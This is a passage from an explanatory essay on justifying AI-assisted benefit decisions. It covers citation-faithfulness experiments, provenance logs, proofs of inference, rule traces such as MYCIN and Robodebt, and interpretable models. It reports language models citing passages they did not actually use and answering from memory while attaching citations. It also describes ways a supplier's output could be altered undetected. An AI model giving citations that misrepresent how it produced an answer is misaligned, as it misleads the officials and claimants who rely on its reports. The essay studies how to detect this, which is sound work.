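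3. The model answers again, and software checks whether the matching sentence now cites the altered passage.

In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of an episode of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

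A moved citation is evidence only if the planted words moved it. Khan and Bhuyan therefore run the model on the same passages without the planted words, and subtract:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

In the main version of the test, the second term is zero by design. The researchers chose a passage that the model's original answer did not cite for that sentence. They also set the model to pick the likeliest token every time, so when removing the four words restores the original input, the model repeats its original answer.

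The control matters much more when the planted words are in a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. On one set of questions, the model cited such passages in 58 of 69 cases (84%) with the planted words and in all 69 without them. The 84% counts any citation of the passage, wherever it appears in the answer. Counting only citations for the matching sentence gives 13%. A similar problem may have inflated the 55% that Wallat and colleagues reported.

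On Natural Questions (NQ), a set of questions that people entered into a search engine, the main version's attributable rate was 14.0% (52 of 371 claims). The other columns below show three search agents that other teams trained from the same base model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers.

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
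| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Rewarding correct answers left the rate about where it was, which makes sense because an agent that answers correctly but cites the wrong passage still gets the full reward for its answer. Only R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth is hard to attribute to chance. The study could reliably detect changes of about seven percentage points, so it may have missed smaller improvements. The researchers also gave every model the same fixed passages, but the agents had learned to run their own searches and might cite differently when they do.

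The probe provides less certain evidence about the original citations. The model may have used the passage about Ledger on the first run, and a few matching words may have drawn the marker to a different passage on the second. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that the altered passage contains the words of the claim, so citing it could count as obeying the instruction to answer from the passages.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, avoid that ambiguity by changing the fact instead of the citation. They replace a date or number in every retrieved passage with a false one and ask the model the same question again. If the model gives the false value, it used the passages, and if it repeats the original value, it relied on memory. When asked when the first iPhone came out, one model followed the altered passages and answered 1967, so its citation was faithful even though the claim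 was false. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory. Four of the models cited regularly, and they attached citations to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about as often as to claims from the passages.

The rate depends on how believable the false value is. For one model, it fell from 8.2% to 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years instead of 18 to 40. A model is arguably right to reject an absurd date.

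Automated support checks could not identify the claims that came from the model's memory. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to models choosing passages that agree with what they have already written. But in their test the altered passages contradicted those claims, and the software missed the contradiction, which a careful human reader might have caught. In ordinary use, memory and source usually agree, and when they do, reading the source cannot show which of them produced the claim.

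Both studies used small models. Khan and Bhuyan's have about 7 billion weights, and the largest that Abbas and colleagues tested has about 15 billion. Within one family of models, the share of claims from memory tended to rise with size, but it isn't safe to assume that trend extends to frontier systems. Abbas and colleagues left out closed models because part of their work needs token probabilities that providers don't reveal. Swapping a fact requires only changing the documents and getting a second answer, so a customer who supplies the documents could try it on a closed model.

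The closest evidence on frontier models comes from *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a competition entry on answering scientific questions. When the retrieved passages were noisy, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered mostly from what they had learned in training. GPT-5.5 scored 0.417 on "citation faithfulness", compared with 0.758 for the team's own system. Despite its name, that score measures whether the passages support the answer, so it doesn't show whether the model used them.

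Whether the model used the rule it cites matters when people rely on the assistant without checking every case. It makes no difference to a single decision if the official has read the whole rule and found that it supports the refusal. Suppose the government raises the savings limit to 20,000 euros and the public body updates its documents. An assistant that learned the old limit might still recommend refusing a claimant with 18,000 euros, and link to the amended paragraph. An official who opened the link would notice the error, but one who had found the last fifty citations correct might not open it. The public body could check for this problem in advance by changing the limit in a test copy of the regulation and rerunning some old claims.

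## Records of origin and processing as the justification

To explain last spring's refusals, a public body has to know which model, guidance and prompt the assistant was using at the time. It may be unable to find out if the supplier changed the model without changing its name, a colleague overwrote the guidance, or nobody saved the prompt. Request logging is off by default on Amazon's Bedrock service, which runs models for business customers, according to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a page by the consultancy noze. A provenance record avoids this problem because ordinary software writes it as each step happens, so its accuracy doesn't depend on how well the model describes itself.

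*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) makes the legal case for evidence of this kind. Someone facing a tax audit can read the published selection rule and still wonder whether the authority applied it or an official acted on a whim. Kroll and colleagues therefore want authorities to be able to prove "procedural regularity", meaning that they made each decision under announced rules and applied those rules consistently. Publishing source code is not enough. In machine learning, the code contains the learning method, while the rule that decides cases comes from the data. A result may also depend on the state of the machine at the time. Kroll points out on an LSE blog that a later reviewer can't recreate that state, and so can't confirm from the code that the result was correct.

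Kroll and colleagues accept that regularity doesn't make the rules good. Kim (2017) replies in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that technical tools alone won't prevent discrimination, because bias often comes from broader social processes rather than the code.

### What the record contains

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, published PROV, a general vocabulary for provenance. Its three basic terms are entity, activity and agent. An entity is a thing, such as a bank statement or a recommendation. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity. Links such as "used", "was generated by" and "was associated with" connect them. If a colleague typed the date of Ms A's compensation payment into her file, the typing is an activity, the colleague is an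 agent, and the compensation letter and the finished file are entities. A reviewer can follow the links back from the refusal to the letter and notice that the date in the file differs from the date in the letter.

A full record for an AI assistant has three layers:

| Layer | Contents | In Ms A's case |
|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | Where each document and figure came from, and who changed it | The bank statement, the compensation letter, the typed date, the edition of the regulation |
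| Model lineage | The model's version, weights and training data, and any fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) | The supplier's model, plus any training on the public body's past decisions |
| Run log | The prompt, retrieved passages, calls to other software, settings and output | The official's request, the paragraphs the search program returned, the text of the recommendation |

The run log should store the retrieved passages themselves, because linked pages may change. Model lineage is usually the hardest layer to obtain, since suppliers of closed models don't publish the weights or the full training data.

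### Making the record tamper-evident

In a dispute, Ms A has little reason to trust a log that the public body could have edited. Two standard tools, hash functions and digital signatures, address this problem. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, which is 64 characters long for the common function SHA-256. Changing one digit of a date in the file produces a completely different string, and there is no known practical way to make another file with the same SHA-256 hash. A digital signature is made with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file.

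A tamper-evident log combines them:

1. Software hashes every item, such as the claim file, the prompt and the output, and writes the hashes into a log entry.
2. Each entry also includes the hash of the entry before it, so a change to an old entry breaks every later link.
3. The public body signs the latest entry.
4. It regularly sends the latest hash to someone outside, such as a regulator.

Without the last step, the body could rewrite the whole log and sign it again. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) proposes using a public blockchain to rule out back-dating.

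A hash can also serve as a commitment, a way of fixing a secret now and revealing it later. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, judges, police and companies publish commitments to surveillance actions that they can't yet disclose. The grant-paying body could do the same with its rule for choosing which claims to investigate for fraud. It would add a long random number to the rule before hashing it, so that nobody could find the rule by hashing guesses. A court given the rule and the number could later check that the body hadn't changed the rule.

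None of this makes an entry true. If the colleague typed the wrong date, the log will preserve the wrong date perfectly.

### Proving which model ran

A supplier can also sign a false entry about its own model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money. Engineers call running a trained model "inference", and a proof of inference lets a reviewer confirm which model ran without running it again:

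1. The supplier publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. It runs the model on the prompt and keeps every intermediate number.
3. It commits to those numbers too, so it can't adjust them later.
4. It proves that each number follows from earlier ones by the model's own arithmetic.

Checking every number would be as much work as running the model. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, avoids this with the sumcheck protocol, a method from 1992. Let *C*(*x*) be the error in step *x*, which is zero if the supplier did that step correctly. The supplier has to prove that

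Σ *m*(*x*) · *C*(*x*) = 0

where the sum covers all the steps. The multipliers *m*(*x*) depend on random numbers that the supplier learns only after committing, so it can't arrange for errors to cancel out. For 2ⁿ steps there are *n* rounds. In each, the supplier sends a short polynomial, and the reviewer checks it against the previous round and replies with a random number, which halves the number of terms left in the sum. At the end the reviewer has a single value to check. A false claim survives with probability of at most *nd*/|*F*|, where *d* is the degree of the polynomials and |*F*| is the number of values the reviewer can draw from, about 2¹²⁴ in Sable. Solberg puts the error for the whole system at 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one in 10³¹.

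The supplier's software can derive the random numbers by hashing everything it has sent so far, so no live reviewer is needed and the proof becomes a file that an auditor can check years later.

A zero-knowledge proof also hides the numbers, so the reviewer learns that the committed model gave this output but nothing else about the weights. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, produces proofs of this kind. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that someone with about 19,000 of them could reconstruct the entire model. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

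These proofs now take much less time to produce. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. The table gives Solberg's reported figures for Sable and those for FlashProve from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion weights, about 17 billion active per token) | Qwen2.5-32B (about 32 billion weights) |
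| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check on one processor thread or core | About 21 seconds | About 19 seconds |

The two cost ratios use different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient. Solberg prices a proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, which is negligible compared with the cost of an official's time.

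The remaining obstacles have more to do with what the proofs cover. Both systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token as the original at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text, so the proof applies to customers' answers only if the supplier serves them the whole-number version. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, says that FlashProve checks only one token per proof by default and accepts a truncated reply as a valid shorter one. A supplier could then remove a closing sentence about the injury-compensation exception without invalidating the proof. Sable's proof covers every generated token and the rule for stopping. Pogorelec adds that Anthropic doesn't promise that FlashProve's paper, its formally verified protocol and its running code all match.

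Checks that need less computation give less assurance. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the supplier commits to a run in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals only the values along a path through the network. An older full proof took 388.3 seconds on the comparison model. Checking one path can miss a change elsewhere in the network. Special hardware can also attest to the software it runs, but noze notes that NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its guarantee for H100 chips. In noze's view, the evidence a company can show an auditor in practice today is its log.

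Proofs about training are at an earlier stage. *ZKPROV* (2025) aims to prove where a model's training data came from while keeping the data private. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested proofs of training on models with up to 13 billion weights. For the largest model, proving the steps the method covers took 130.6 seconds on 512 tokens, a tiny fraction of the text in a full training run.

### Why a rerun may give a different answer

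With a full log, the official can check the output by running the query again. Setting the software to pick the most likely token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding, rules out random choice as a source of differences. The answer may still differ, because computers round the numbers inside the model, and rounded sums depend on the order of addition. For example, suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010.

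A supplier's computers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added, which can slightly change the result. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites Thinking Machines Lab for the view that this is a main reason hosted models give varying answers. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and everything after it may change too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) used greedy decoding in 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Accuracy varied substantially between them in a common 16-bit number format and hardly at all in a 32-bit one. *Stochastic CHAOS* also describes software that makes repeated runs identical, and Sable's whole-number arithmetic has the same effect.

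So when a rerun of Ms A's claim produces an approval, it suggests that the recommendation was fragile, though it doesn't prove that someone falsified the log. If four reruns in ten approve the claim, the official should give the original refusal very little weight. But ten identical refusals would be no evidence that refusal was right. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), which partly closes the gap between number formats, warns that a model can be repeatable and still wrong.

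### What was available and what mattered

A run log might list ten passages that the search program gave the assistant. All ten were available, but perhaps only two affected the answer, and these need not be the ones it cited. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, combine a log of the retrieved passages with a removal test. They take away one passage, generate the answer again and measure the change:

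influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in its citations

The score for each change runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). A passage the model cited gets the label "hallucinated citation" if it scores below a threshold, and a passage it didn't cite gets the label "uncited influential" if it scores above that threshold.

The test used 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, a set designed to require facts from more than one document. A small model with 3 billion weights received ten passages per question and could cite two. Simple text matching marked 53.5% of its answers correct, though it may have marked some correct answers wrong. The model scored 71.6% for citing the documents that HotpotQA lists as the right ones, so it often cited good sources and still failed to produce the expected answer.

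Those figures don't measure influence. The removal test needs 11 runs per question, so Faizan and Alharthi switched it off for the full set and report only one example, a question about whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited the two right documents. In the removal test, one of the two cited documents and seven of the eight uncited ones counted as influential.

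The labels make this sound more alarming than it is. The threshold is normally the median score for the question, so at least half of the passages count as influential whatever their scores. The average score in the example was 0.97. With ten passages and a maximum score of 1, none can have scored below about 0.65, so removing even the supposedly weak passages changed much of the output. The score also counts rewording as a change. "Both were American" and "Yes, both American directors" give the same answer, but they share only two of five distinct words, so the change is scored as 0.6.

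A better version for benefit claims would record only whether the recommendation changes. It would still miss the influence of duplicated information. If the payment date appears in both the compensation letter and a case summary, removing either one alone may have no effect. Faizan and Alharthi add that a passage can shift the model's probabilities without changing the text, so a passage with a low score may still have influenced the model.

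### Tracing an answer to training data

The run log also leaves out whatever the model learned in training, such as an outdated savings limit that it picked up from old web pages. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that looks for such sources by matching text. It works on the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data:

1. The tool finds the longest word sequences in an answer that also appear, word for word, in the training data.
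2. It keeps the longer and rarer ones.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks them by how closely they relate to the prompt and the answer.

The training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool can search it quickly because it keeps an alphabetical index of the text. It took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer on 98 conversations. In one example, the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool found those words in the training data.

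Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a match as a cause of the answer or as evidence for it. The model might have written the same sentence without that document, and the document might be wrong. Text matching also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace trailed another method by 29.7 to 45.3 points on a measure of how high the true source ranks.

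Influence functions address the causal question directly. They estimate how much an output would change if one training example counted slightly more:

influence of example *z* = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *f* is the output of interest, such as the probability of the word "refuse", and *L*(*z*) is the model's error on the training example. The symbol ∇ lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight changes. *H* is a table of how each slope of the total training error changes as each weight changes. For a model with 32 billion weights, *H* would have about 10²¹ entries. The method also needs a separate ∇*L*(*z*) for every training example, and Liu and colleagues consider it intractable for trillions of tokens. So a reviewer of an open model can find matches quickly without establishing a cause, or estimate causes with a method that takes too much computation to run over all the training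 data. Outsiders can't do either for a closed model.

### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, whose duties take effect in stages, requires logs for "high-risk" systems. These generally include systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for benefits.

- Article 12 requires that the system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help providers and users monitor how the system operates.
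- Article 19 requires providers, the companies that supply such systems, to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.
- Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, such as the public body handling Ms A's claim, for the logs under their control. They also have to monitor the system's operation.

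Article 12 sets out detailed minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. These include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For a benefits system, the article doesn't explicitly require the log to contain the prompt or the retrieved passages, and none of the three articles mentions hashes, signatures or proofs of inference. If a body keeps its logs for only six months, they could also be gone by the time an appeal reaches a court.

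Suppose the public body goes well beyond these duties and keeps a perfect record of Ms A's claim. The record contains the bank statement, the compensation letter, the current regulation with its exception, the prompt and the recommendation to refuse. Every hash matches, and a proof confirms that the committed model wrote the text. The record would be just as perfect if the payment were 14 months old and the refusal correct. To tell the two cases apart, the official has to apply the exception to the figures.

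The record becomes more useful once the official has found the error. If the retrieved passages lacked the exception, the search program probably caused the mistake. The body can then search its logs for other claimants with recent compensation whose recommendations were based on the same incomplete set of rules.

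## Rule traces as the justification

Software can apply the exception to Ms A's figures if a programmer first writes the regulation out as explicit rules. It can also print its steps as a rule trace. Her savings need only three rules:

- Rule 1: Countable savings above 16,000 euros bar a claimant from the grant.
- Rule 2: Countable savings are total savings minus exempt compensation.
- Rule 3: Injury compensation is exempt unless the claimant received it more than 12 months before the claim.

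| Line | Basis | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bank statement | Total savings | 18,000 euros |
| 2 | Compensation letter | Injury compensation within that total | 5,000 euros |
| 3 | Compensation letter | Time from payment to claim | 8 months |
| 4 | Rule 3 | Is 8 more than 12? No | The 5,000 euros are exempt |
| 5 | Rule 2 | 18,000 − 5,000 | 13,000 euros |
| 6 | Rule 1 | Is 13,000 more than 16,000? No | The savings rule does not bar her |

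The trace is faithful because the program prints the steps that produce its answer. If the program had skipped Rule 3, line 5 would show 18,000 euros and line 6 would end in a refusal. Ms A can check the first three lines against her papers, and a lawyer can compare the other three with the regulation. If the payment were 14 months old, line 4 would give the opposite result and the trace would correctly end in a refusal.

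### MYCIN and the missing reasons

Programs that print their rules on request date from the 1970s. One of the first was MYCIN, a Stanford University program that advised doctors on which bacteria were causing an infection and which drugs to give. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN prints the rule it is trying to apply. Under this rule, three facts MYCIN has already established about the bacterium are strong evidence for a particular family of bacteria if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. Typing WHY again brings up the next rule, which uses the family to identify the species. Typing HOW shows where an established fact came from. MYCIN had used another rule to establish one of the facts. For a second fact, it prints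 "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

MYCIN also recorded which rules had failed and which condition each had failed on, so it could explain why it had not reached a particular conclusion. A claimant could use a similar feature to ask why an exception did not apply to her.

In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, Clancey describes how little these answers helped when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule told MYCIN not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under 8, because the drug builds up in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN could print the rule but had no record of the reason for it. A doctor can follow the rule without knowing the reason, but knowing it also lets the doctor tell when to break the rule, such as when the infection might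 kill the child and discoloured teeth may be the lesser harm.

A printed rule can also mislead a reader about what a condition is for. Another of MYCIN's rules applied to patients who were over 17 and alcoholic. Clancey explains that the rule's writers included the age condition because they assumed that children are not alcoholics, but a reader could mistake it for medical evidence. The trace is faithful, since the program checked the age, but it doesn't show that the check rests on a social assumption.

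Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares such programs to someone who bakes a cake from a recipe without knowing why it contains baking powder. The program's designers knew the reasons for its rules, but nobody recorded them because the program runs correctly without them. His solution was to have software write the program and keep a record of how it did so. XPLAIN rebuilt much of a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug, in three steps:

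1. People supplied facts, such as that digitalis and low potassium can both disturb the heart's rhythm in the same way.
2. They also supplied general methods, such as looking for anything that makes a patient more sensitive to a drug and reducing the dose if it is present.
3. XPLAIN combined the two into specific instructions, such as checking potassium before setting the dose, and recorded which facts and methods lay behind each.

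A doctor who asked about the potassium check could then see the medical reason as well as the rule. The reason is only as good as the facts and methods people supplied, but a reviewer can at least read those.

Missing reasons matter less in benefits work than in medicine, because an official usually can't set a clear rule aside when its purpose doesn't fit the case. They become important when a rule's wording is ambiguous. Suppose Ms A's compensation had arrived in monthly instalments over two years. Rule 3 doesn't specify whether the 12 months run from each instalment or from the last one, and an official would want to know why the exception exists before choosing. A programmer who encodes the rule also has to choose, and the trace would show the result of that choice but not the reason for it.

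### Law written as code

Statutes are well suited to explicit rules because many of their provisions are definitions. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into rules for Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Their first version of section 1(1)(a) makes a person a British citizen if

- the person was born in the United Kingdom,
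- the birth was on or after the day the Act came into force, and
- a parent was a British citizen on that date.

"The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program" keeps its rules close to the wording of the Act so that people can check one against the other. In a sample session, the user answers questions about Peter, who was born in the UK in May 1983, and about his father William. The program derives that Peter is a citizen under section 1(1), and when the user types "how", it prints the rule and the findings that satisfied each condition.

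Exceptions are harder to encode. The usual method is to add a condition that begins with "not" and treat it as met whenever the program can't prove the opposite, so an exception applies only if the file shows that it does. If Ms A's compensation letter were missing, the program would find no exempt money and refuse the grant. The trace would be faithful, but to catch the error she would need to notice that it didn't mention her compensation.

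A second "not" can reverse the law's meaning. The Act treats a newborn baby found abandoned in the UK as the child of a parent who qualifies, unless someone shows the contrary. A programmer might encode this so that the baby is a citizen if the program can't prove that neither parent qualifies. The obvious way to define "neither parent qualifies" is to use the same method again, so that it holds whenever the program can't prove that one does. When nobody knows who the parents are, the program then reasons as follows:

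1. It looks for a parent who qualifies and finds none.
2. It concludes that neither parent qualifies.
3. It treats this as showing the contrary.
4. It fails to find that the baby is a citizen.

The Act is meant to have the opposite effect. Sergot and colleagues noticed the problem and rewrote the rule so that the program has to identify both parents before it can conclude that neither qualifies. The mistake would have been hard to spot by reading a trace of the faulty version, because the lines of the trace resemble the words of the Act. Running the program on the case of a baby with unknown parents would have exposed it at once.

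Sadri, then a student, did the translation in two months without expert legal help, which suggests that the first draft of such a program need not take much time or legal expertise. Keeping it correct was harder. A later section made some children legitimate when their parents married, so the team had to change "parent of" to "parent of, on a given date" in every rule that used it. Once there were hundreds of rules, the team found that whether a change was easy depended largely on luck.

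The Act also contains terms that programmers cannot reduce to a calculation, such as "good character" and "reasonable excuse". Lawyers call these terms open-textured because nobody can list in advance everything they cover. The program's simplest response was a conditional answer, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. This answer is accurate, but it leaves a person to decide the disputed question. If an official decides that a claimant had no reasonable excuse for a late form, the trace can record "reasonable excuse: no", but the claimant still needs the official's reasons.

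Users can misunderstand even ordinary words. When Swartout watched medical staff use the older digitalis program, one of them hesitated over whether a patient's kidney function was "stable", because it was abnormal but not changing. In the program, "stable" meant "not changing". A user who took it to mean "normal" would have entered a wrong fact, and every later step would have followed correctly from it.

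### Language models that write the rules

Language models can now draft such rules from the text of a law. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes the rules and a solver, a program that evaluates logical and arithmetical conditions, applies them to each case. The same facts and rules always give the same answer, and each rule carries a citation to the legislation. All three researchers are affiliated with Aethis, which sells the system, so they have a commercial interest in the results.

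An experiment compared the solver with language models on 225 scenarios about British naturalisation, an invented law on spacecraft crews and an invented construction insurance policy. The expected answers came from the same rules that the solver was applying, so its agreement with all of them is less impressive than it sounds. No language model wrote those rules, so the scenarios test how well language models apply rules, but not how well they write them.

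Language models had most trouble with exceptions to exceptions. In the spacecraft law, crew members must have 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital, and anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt whatever their age or mission. As a formula:

ready to fly = (500 hours AND licence) OR (aged 60 or over AND NOT orbital) OR (1,000 hours)

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence fails the first two parts but passes the third, which is enough. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly rejected this person in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 was right each time.

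In March 2026, Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right. All seven errors were wrongful rejections, and ten further runs of each of those scenarios produced no correct answers. When prompted to consider every exemption separately, the model made four wrongful rejections instead of seven, but it also made 20 wrongful approvals.

Most of the failures had disappeared by April. With the same prompt and model name, Opus 4.6 scored 67 out of 68. GPT-5.4, which had missed two of the 58 insurance scenarios, got all of them right. Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60 on the spacecraft scenarios. Simpson and colleagues found no announcement of a new version of any of these models.

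They then wrote 20 harder insurance scenarios. The solver and GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort got all 20 right. GPT-5.4 at its default setting and Sonnet 4.6 each got 19, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 18. These models are now out of date, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes of this kind.

The silent change matters more to a reviewer than the scores. A public body that tested Opus 4.6 in March and kept the results as evidence would have been using a model that behaved differently in April. An explicit rule set stays the same until someone edits it, and the body can keep every old version. But this only counts against relying on a supplier's model name, because an open-weight model run on the body's own computers would not change silently either. A proof of inference could also reveal a substitution.

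Another test used 949 cases from nine tasks in LegalBench, a public set of legal reasoning problems. Here language models did help write the rules, and Sonnet 4.6 read each text and extracted the facts for the solver. The combination got 900 cases right (94.8%), while Opus 4.7 alone got 879 and Sonnet 4.6 alone got 871. GPT-5.4 did much worse, mostly because of the prompt. On one task, removing the worked examples from the prompt raised the model's score from 83 to 143 out of 154.

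The advantage was clearest on tasks that combine several conditions. Simpson and colleagues picked three such tasks because they suited the system. On the six tasks they chose at random, the lead over the two Claude models was small enough to be due to chance. Those six tasks account for 46 of the combination's 49 errors. Most of them ask about a single condition, so the answer depends largely on how the language model interpreted the text.

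When a language model extracts the facts, the trace is faithful only to the steps after extraction. Suppose the model misreads the date on Ms A's compensation letter and reports 14 months instead of 8. Lines 4 to 6 of the trace would apply the rules correctly and end in a refusal. Line 3 would not explain how the model arrived at 14, so the official would have to open the letter to find the error.

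Simpson and colleagues also state that correct execution does not guarantee correct rules. Independent experts have not reviewed the rules that the language models wrote. Simpson and colleagues rely on experts to write test cases that a new rule set must pass before use, but these tests catch only the mistakes that someone thought to look for. For example, a rule might count the 12 months back from the date of the decision instead of the date of the claim. Every test case decided on the day of the claim would pass. But if Ms A's claim took five months to process, the program would calculate 13 months and refuse it.

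### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, applied a rule that had no basis in law. It compared the fortnightly income that benefit recipients had reported with annual figures from the tax office. When the two didn't match and the recipient didn't supply other evidence, the government spread the tax office's figure evenly over the period of employment, often the whole year, and used the average to calculate a debt.

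In an invented case, a benefit pays 600 dollars a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above 100. A man earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses his job. He claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights of the year and truthfully reports no income. His annual income is 26,000 dollars, which averages 1,000 dollars a fortnight over the 26 fortnights.

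| While he was on the benefit | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | 0 | 1,000 |
| Reduction per fortnight | 0 | 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = 450 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | 600 | 150 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | 7,800 | 1,950 |

The government had correctly paid him 7,800 dollars, but by this method it would demand 5,850 back.

A rule trace of this calculation would be faithful and its arithmetic correct. But the legislation based the benefit on income in each fortnight, and an annual average doesn't show what someone earned in any particular fortnight. In *Amato v Commonwealth* (2019), Australia's Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that a debt based on averaging was not valid. When the court approved the settlement of a class action in 2021, the judge said the government had unlawfully claimed more than 1.7 billion dollars from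 about 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

Robodebt is evidence against the idea that a faithful trace is enough, but it also shows that an explicit rule can be reviewed without examining individual cases. In 2014, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging did not fit the legislation, and they needed only a description of the rule to see this. With a language model, they would have had no such rule to read. The department went ahead despite this advice, and because software applied the rule to everyone, the same error reached hundreds of thousands of people before a court ruled on it.

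### Models simple enough to read

Many official decisions depend on a prediction, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and no statute supplies the rules for making it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that in such cases developers should learn a model from data but keep it simple enough to read. Points-based credit scorecards are an old example of such a model.

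Her objection to explaining a complex model afterwards is partly logical. A perfectly faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about the model somewhere. If it matches the model in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which cases those are.

Rudin compares COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to assess defendants, with a short list of rules that a program called CORELS learned from data on defendants in Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is

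- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
- someone of any age with more than three earlier offences.

For everyone else, the model predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can work out the prediction in seconds and notice a mistyped age or an offence that belongs to someone else. The defendant can also see that the first rule treats being a young man as a risk in itself. They can then challenge that specific rule, though being able to read it doesn't make it fair.

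The usual reply is that complex models are more accurate, and that accuracy matters to the people affected. If a complex model is right in 95% of cases and a readable one in 90%, the readable one makes 500 more wrong decisions in every 10,000. Rudin answers that the accuracy gap is often small or absent when the data consists of meaningful columns, such as age and number of offences, and that developers should have to look for a readable model before claiming that none will do. This answer is persuasive for data of that kind, but much less so for letters, medical reports and other free text, where no short list of rules comes close to the accuracy of a current language model.

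A public body can sometimes avoid the choice by using a language model to extract facts from the documents and then applying explicit rules to reach a decision. In the LegalBench test, this combination was at least as accurate overall as the same language model alone. In Ms A's case, the official would have three extracted facts to check against a bank statement and a letter.

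## Internal mechanisms as the justification

The language model that extracts those facts has no explicit rules to print, so the nearest equivalent of a rule trace for its part of the work is a mechanistic explanation of what happened inside the network.

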